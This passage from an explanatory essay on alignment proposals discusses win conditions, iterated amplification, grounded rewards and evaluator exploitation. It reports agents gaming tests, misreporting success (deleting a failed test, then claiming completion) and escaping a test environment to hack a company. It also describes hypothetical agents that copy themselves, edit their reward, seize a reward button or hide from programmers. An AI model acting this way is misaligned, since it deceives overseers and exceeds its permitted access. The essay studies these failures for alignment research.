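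A language model's judgement of its own steps can therefore be good enough to guide a search. But nothing corrected the critic while it worked. Li and colleagues prove that their search will almost certainly produce an answer if its budget is large enough, assuming the critic's scores keep rising along at least one path. They do not prove that the answer will be right. The experiments also involved no actions with lasting effects, so the agent could freely return to any earlier node.

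*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) tests a model on working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The search scored candidates by similarity, so it gave high scores to some wrong molecules that closely resembled the right one. Even with this imperfect scoring, the paper's method identified 91.0% of the molecules exactly, compared with 89.8% for an existing tree search.

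### Gaming a score and losing the thread

An agent that cheats on its tests and a vending agent that reports a $2 fee to the FBI both fail their users, but the cheating agent may be entirely coherent, with a high score as its only goal. The vending agent's actions are hard to explain as the pursuit of any goal.

Gaming a test can take sustained effort. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents that kept switching aims would probably not have got that far.

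Most cases are less clear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then declared the conversion complete. It had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before, so it had not simply forgotten. But a single false summary is weak evidence of a steady aim to look successful.

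Asking an agent about its own behaviour does not settle whether that behaviour was acceptable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes the AI Security Institute's tests of five models. When the testers asked the models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

A better method is to change what earns the score and see whether the behaviour changes too. Morandin and colleagues did this for Go when they gave a program a different target and it stopped wasting points. Some of Vaid's experiments allow a similar comparison, because they changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted". An agent pursuing only acceptance should have avoided a cheat labelled "rejected", yet most agents copied that as well. Some may have done so in case it worked the next time. Still,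 much of this copying looks more like imitation than pursuit of a score alone.

Overall cheating rates don't settle the question either. A rate of about 63% could mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheats in about 16 of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the rest, which would be a consistent policy, or that it cheats in five out of eight runs of every scenario, which would be closer to chance. Only repeated runs of the same scenario can distinguish the two patterns.

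### Systematic and random failures

Hägele and colleagues used repeated runs to measure this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. From their division of error into consistent bias and random variance, they defined

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, on questions about safety and on SWE-bench, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. For SWE-bench, they recorded a 1 for each test that the code passed and a 0 for each one it failed, and measured the squared distance from a perfect row of ones. Three imaginary agents show how this works:

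| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same half of the tests | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Passes each test 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

On a task scored this way, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that failed a test would pass it on a fresh attempt.

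Hägele and colleagues mainly found that errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard tasks take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions than the median were more incoherent than those with fewer, although both groups scored about equally well. On easy questions, errors were less random in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, the randomness of errors stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy.

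Hägele and colleagues also built a case in which the correct aim was known exactly, training networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Performance improved with network size, and bias fell faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned the correct aim sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

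The measure is weaker evidence for this conclusion than its name suggests. Because it is a share of the remaining error, it can rise while an agent becomes more dependable. In the table, the agent that passes 90% of its tests has the highest error-incoherence, but its results vary less than those of the agent that passes half. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more error-incoherence.

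The link with length may not be causal either, since an attempt can become long because something has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone does not make a model less coherent.

An agent with a single aim can also produce varied results, since it may try different routes and succeed only sometimes. On SWE-bench, the study measures error against the tests, so an agent that cheated its way past every test would have no measured error. The study therefore cannot detect the kind of gaming that Gray Swan looks for.

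Hägele and colleagues address part of this problem by dividing bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind. They worry that it will come to dominate when an objective is badly specified, because greater capability reduces the other errors. Their forecast of accidents therefore applies best to tasks with a good standard of success. When the standard is poor, their reasoning suggests that agents will consistently pursue the wrong thing, as Claude Opus 4.6 arguably did when it kept the refund.

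### Where the consistency comes from

Agents now finish many long tasks that have no exact verifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition, earlier models drifted in long sessions and lost track when they had to weigh five ideas at once. Cognition now lets Claude Fable 5 work overnight. The story is promotional, but the improvement it describes is consistent with the rise in the Remote Labor Index.

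Search through an exact simulator cannot explain this consistency, because most of these tasks have no such simulator. Training is a more likely source. MuZero's trained policy could often do without search, and R1-Zero learned to recheck its work during training. An agent could apply such habits to work that nobody can check exactly. Instructions and procedures also help, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

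Agents on practical tasks also sometimes get feedback as they work. A program fails to compile, a supplier asks for a missing address, or a customer complains. Each of these can reveal a mistake while there is still time to fix it, though none shows whether the whole task has succeeded.

Even imperfect error correction makes a large difference on a long task. Suppose a project takes 200 actions, and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error that ruins the result unless the agent repairs it. An agent that never notices its errors will succeed on 13% of such projects. One that catches and repairs nine errors in ten will succeed on 82%. Hägele and colleagues also expect error correction to make agents more coherent.

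The evidence does not show how much each of these sources contributes, and they are not equally available. A coding agent gets an error message within seconds. A shop agent may wait weeks to learn that it ordered too much stock. An agent whose policy paper slowly departs from its brief may get no signal until somebody reads the paper. Until then, it has to judge the draft by a standard that may have shifted with the draft.

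## Proposals for replacing the win condition

An agent that judges its own work by a drifting standard needs an external correction. In AlphaZero, the win condition provides it by defining the objective, scoring finished lines of search and labeling the training data. Three designs for more general AI borrow from systems like AlphaZero, but each relies on something weaker than a win for at least one of these functions.

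### Thinking longer in place of tree search

Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* keeps AlphaGo Zero's training loop but drops the tree search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay from October 2017, he starts with a weak policy A, a model that predicts what the whole system will eventually decide in a given situation. The loop then repeats two steps:

1. *Amplification.* The system calls A many times on one problem. A might split a question into parts, answer each and combine the answers, or it might keep working notes and revise them many times.
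2. *Distillation.* Training teaches A to give the result of all those calls directly.

A trip planner built this way might choose a family's weekend destination by first querying itself about which places are close, which have something to do in the rain and what each would cost. After training, it would recommend a place immediately and could use its calls for harder questions.

Christiano wants to replace the win condition because nobody knows where to get a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. He views AlphaGo Zero as applying a method for improving a policy until the policy stops changing. If the method also preserves *alignment*, meaning that the system keeps trying to do what people want, the result should be both powerful and aligned. He does not think tree search aimed at a simple real-world goal would preserve alignment. Longer deliberation might, if the starting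 policy is already close to aligned.

Charlie Steiner raised the obvious difficulty in the comments on Christiano's 2019 reposting of the essay. He wrote that tree search can improve a Go program because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the program's predictions from departing from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

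Steiner then admitted misreading the proposal as a search for predictions that confirm themselves, when Christiano meant breaking tasks into parts. But Steiner repeated the point about winning to another commenter, Gurkenglas. Even two players who move at random will finish a simulated game of Go, and one will win, but A gets no such signal while it deliberates.

A small example shows what the signal adds. Suppose a game has three positions left, each with one legal move, and ends in a win for White. Every position is therefore worth +1 to White, but an evaluator initially values them at 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4. In each round, training replaces each position's value with the current value of the next one.

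| Round | The result corrects the last position | The last position keeps its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.4, +1 | 0.5, −0.4, −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4, +1, +1 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 |
| 3 | +1, +1, +1 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 |

Without the game's result, the values become consistent with one another one round sooner, but they settle on a number that makes a won game look lost. A test for consistency alone would not detect the error.

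Gurkenglas suggested that iterated amplification has an anchor of its own, because the chain of consultation can end with a person who has no A left to consult. Steiner agreed that this applies when collecting training data. The person's unaided answer would then take the place of the last value in the table, and it can spread back through the chain whether it is right or wrong.

The starting policy's intentions thus serve as the objective, and the amplified answers label the training data, but nothing gives an exact score at the end of a line of thought. The labels are also less independent than a game's result, because A helped produce them. If A makes the same mistake across its calls, as o4-mini did, combining the answers will not remove it, and training will pass it on.

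### A Go player that is good at something else

Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, separates capability from alignment, which a Go program's win rate combines. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's scheme.) A program can be aligned but weak, meaning that its play is best described as trying to win even though it loses to moderately skilled opponents. It can also be capable but misaligned, meaning that it is very good at producing games with some property other than its own victory.

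Mennen explains that one can build the second kind by running Monte Carlo tree search on a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. The search will find moves that steer the game through positions the network rates highly.

Suppose the network gives high values to boards on which the stones form symmetrical patterns. With more search, the program would get better at producing symmetrical boards, even against an opponent who tried to spoil them, but it would still lose at Go. Its moves could fit together as well as AlphaGo Zero's do. The program's aim would come from the network, with search supplying the skill and much of the coherence.

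To some extent, the same thing can happen inside AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates a bad position, the search steers towards it, and if the network underrates a good one, the search avoids it. Mennen says this does not ruin the program because AlphaGo Zero also corrects a rating when its ratings of later positions contradict it. This explanation is incomplete, because the later ratings come from the same network and on their own could pull the first one towards another wrong number, as in the right-hand column of the table. The corrections move towards the truth because some lines of play reach the end of the game.

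According to Mennen, each time the policy is retrained to imitate the search, it loses some skill and some alignment because it only approximates what the search found. AlphaGo Zero still improves because the search adds more than the imitation loses. Mennen thinks iterated amplification should aim for the same balance, in which distillation may introduce errors as long as the next round of amplification can correct them.

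A simple formula makes this condition precise:

error after the next round = k × current error + d

Here d is the error that distillation adds each round, and k is the share of the existing error that amplification fails to remove. If d is 0.02 and amplification removes half the error each round, the error settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04. If amplification cannot detect the error, k is 1, and the error reaches 0.40 after 20 rounds.

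Outside Go, Mennen relies on a human overseer to correct the policy's ratings. The overseer would have to notice that the ratings are wrong and contradict them often enough to change them. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, and scoring them took no human attention. People are much slower and, like METR's maintainers, less consistent. But an overseer can judge matters that no exact rule covers, which is why Christiano's scheme needs one.

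Distillation may be the harder part to make safe, and Ofer, another commenter on Christiano's essay, called it the hardest challenge of the approach. Ofer doubted that a system restricted to training methods people could trust would keep up with an unrestricted one, and gave a 10% chance that building the safe version would take at most five times as long. Christiano had earlier put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for the best agents of one common type at "perhaps as high as 50%". Both figures are personal guesses from before the current generation of AI.

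### Rewards from measured events

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, look to the world for a replacement for the win condition. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced AlphaZero. They acknowledge that earlier agents trained this way never progressed from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards.

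Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. They contrast these with human prejudgement, which language models usually learn from. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe without baking the cake, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was tasty. An agent that learns from experts' ratings cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Other grounded signals include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, the strength of a new material and a shop's profit.

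No single signal would suit an assistant meant to pursue whatever goal its user chooses, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes by selecting and combining measured signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the network.

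Suppose the network takes a weighted sum of the signals, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.3 for heart rate, 0.3 for sleep and 0.4 for steps. The agent considers an honest training programme and two ways of cheating.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Attach the step counter to a paint shaker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
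| Drug the user to sleep longer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The agent starts with the paint shaker. The user complains, and the network changes the weights to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The paint shaker now scores lower than the training programme, so the correction has worked. But the new weights make drugging the user the highest-scoring of the three plans.

Silver and Sutton expect corrections to an agent's reward to succeed often enough. If an agent were maximising paper clip production, signs of human concern could change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise one another's targets when they see someone gaming them, and add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

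The scheme works best for labelling training data. A heart-rate monitor's readings do not depend on the agent's evaluator, so they can contradict its estimates, as a lost game can contradict the prediction of AlphaZero's network. But even an exactly measured signal is still only a proxy, and the objective depends on how well the user's feedback guides the choice of signals.

Grounded rewards also arrive only after the agent has acted, so a search can't use them to score the plans it is considering. For planning, Silver and Sutton suggest a learned model of the world that predicts the results of each action, including the reward. A search through that model would score a plan by a predicted heart rate rather than a measured one, and could share MuZero's weakness on unfamiliar plans.

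### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning agents trained by reinforcement, expects such agents to become very powerful, as Silver and Sutton do. But he argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their scheme would not make the agents safe. The paint shaker and the sleeping drugs are his examples. He also imagines an agent that forces its user to exercise forever, and another that learns of a Spanish exam five years away and steals money around the world in case it helps.

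Byrnes reads the two-level scheme as a small learning system inside the reward. A user presses a "good" or a "bad" button, and the small system sets the weights on perhaps 100 measured signals, such as body mass index or a company's profits. His main objection is that a clever way of choosing the weights does not help if every possible setting rewards dangerous behaviour. Making the user's feedback the overall goal would not solve the problem either, since an agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

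Byrnes supports the claim about every setting with examples, not a proof, and the examples concern agents that pursue their reward extremely well. At lower levels of optimisation, an imperfect score can be useful, as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Byrnes accepts that developers can keep adjusting rewards and retraining their agents for some time. He expects this to fail when an agent becomes good enough at planning to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle and hide what it is doing.

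A second part of his argument applies even if the reward is right. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans with a learned evaluator and receives the true reward only afterwards. A bad plan then leads to a correction, but the correction comes too late for some plans, such as those in which the agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward. AlphaZero did not have this problem in training, because it could lose a game and start the next one from a fresh board.

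An agent may even protect its evaluator from correction. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, though the drug would be rewarding. Similarly, some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is wise for them, but a programmer who relied on rewards to reshape an agent's values would have less reason to welcome such behavior in the agent.

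### Games and the reward button

A commenter under Byrnes's post argued that AlphaZero avoided these difficulties because it is easy to build games whose rewards a player cannot exploit. Reward hacking was therefore "basically a non-concern" in the fields where pure reinforcement learning had its greatest successes. In chess, for example, only winning earns the reward for a win. Byrnes instead argued that those problems were simple enough for the available algorithms, and noted that people learn by something like reinforcement in the real world.

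The commenter concluded, optimistically, that developers would have to solve reward gaming before they could build extremely capable agents. The commenter reasoned that if rewards for practical tasks are easy to game, agents will learn to write papers and code that only look good, and their abilities will stop improving.

Byrnes replied that companies could avoid this problem with a reward button. A person gives the agent a task, such as earning a billion dollars, and presses the button only after seeing the money in the bank and checking how the agent made it. Someone who later regretted pressing the button could undo the training that followed. The agent would have to learn from very few rewards, but Byrnes expects AI to gain that ability anyway. He compares the arrangement to giving an addict a drug that nobody else can make, and thinks it would work until the agent could seize the button.

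The button comes closer to a win condition than a heart-rate monitor does, because a person judges the whole result at the end. It suits tasks where the person who ordered the work can eventually tell whether it succeeded. Byrnes notes that people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He would not trust the button for alignment research, because wrong arguments often convince people in that field. The button has the same weakness when used to judge a policy paper whose readers never learn what its advice would have led to.

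The commenter also objected that waiting for people to grade the work gives up much of the value of automating it, and that a human grader may not recognise work beyond an expert's own ability. But the commenter thought that in many fields checking an answer is much easier than finding one, which would favour the button.

Byrnes expected companies to fix the cheating seen in OpenAI's o3 in the very near future, without new ideas. By December 2026 the record was mixed. OpenAI's newest models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but some other companies' models still cheated in more than half of their runs. OpenAI's results suggest that a developer can train much of this behaviour away.

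### Choosing the plan with the highest score

The third design uses the planning method from board games but not their win condition. An agent generates plans, an evaluator scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan. The evaluator might be a model that predicts how highly a particular person would rate each plan.

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that such an agent is searching for its evaluator's mistakes. He describes two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well at school. In one, the boy comes to care about these things himself. In the other, he cares only about doing what his mother would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, and he consults a mental model of her to predict her evaluation.

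At first the two boys act alike. Then the second boy discovers that his model of his mother rates plans higher when they involve the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. As he grows cleverer, he looks for larger errors in the model. Eventually he finds that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first boy has no reason to look for such a plan, because it would not involve working hard.

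The number of possible plans makes the evaluator's errors a bigger problem. If an agent has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. Even if the evaluator gives an undeserved top score to only one in a trillion, there are 100 million such plans, and a complete search will find them. Turner therefore thinks the difficulty depends little on how complicated the goal is, and he expects the same trouble with an evaluator for planting flowers or petting dogs. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

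Turner's argument applies when a high score is the agent's main or only goal. He clarified that a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is not making this mistake. He also doesn't object to using an evaluator to give rewards in training. The argument doesn't depend on tampering, since the boy in the story never tampers with his mother or her marks.

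For such an agent, the score defines the objective and determines the value of each line of search. It does both jobs exactly, in that the agent always knows which plan scored highest. But the design does not provide for the third job, correcting wrong scores. If a score is too high, no later event reveals the error unless somebody adds an outside source of labels.

### Whether better values avoid the problem

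Turner instead proposes an agent like the first boy, whose values direct his planning but are not what he tries to maximise. Such an agent would consider fewer plans and would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. Wei Dai, a commenter, worried that an AI that does not pick the best possible plan would lose out to one that does. Turner answered that searching every plan wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its evaluator against the worst plans it finds.

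Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero give Turner some support, since its search worked well only when the policy steered it away from moves that the evaluator scored wrongly. A learned habit of not considering certain plans can therefore protect a composite from its evaluator's errors. But MuZero learned this habit by training on real rewards, so the experiments do not show how to get good habits where such rewards are missing.

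In a related criticism, Rohin Shah argued that in nearly every promising design he knows of, people supply information about what is good, and that information influences which plans the AI selects. This can go wrong whether the information ends up in an evaluator or in the agent's values. A mother might instil a slightly wrong value in her son, so that he loves *challenging* work, takes ever harder courses and his grades fall. Someone training an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of them. The AI would then pursue pictures for their own sake, without trying to fool any evaluator.

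Shah also argued that an evaluator does not have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot exploit its remaining errors. Another reply in the discussion suggested two ways to make such exploitation less likely. The evaluator could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and it could refuse plans that would make the agent more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

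Turner argued that imperfect values are less dangerous than an imperfect evaluator. A person who prefers white diamonds and another who prefers pink ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that cared about *evaluations* of diamonds would not. This is plausible when the values are close to the intended ones, though Shah's pictures show that they may not be. Turner's argument also includes no estimate of how often training would produce each kind of error.

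Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. He also pointed out that giving the agent its own values only hides the conflict. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the agent will find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds and that the programmer considers the exploitation of an error. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing.

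A critic argued that if the evaluator only scores plans within the agent's own reasoning, the risk of fooling it doesn't depend on how open-ended the task is. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended setting, so there are more ways to fool an evaluator. A position in the video game *Dota 2* is unlikely to upset a human judge enough to get an absurdly high score, but a real-world plan could play on the judge's insecurities and memories.

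The attack on KataGo supports the critic's point that an evaluator can have serious errors even in a closed game. But in Go, losing the game reveals the error and provides a label for the next round of training. With an open-ended plan, a person would have to provide that label, and they may have been misled by the plan.
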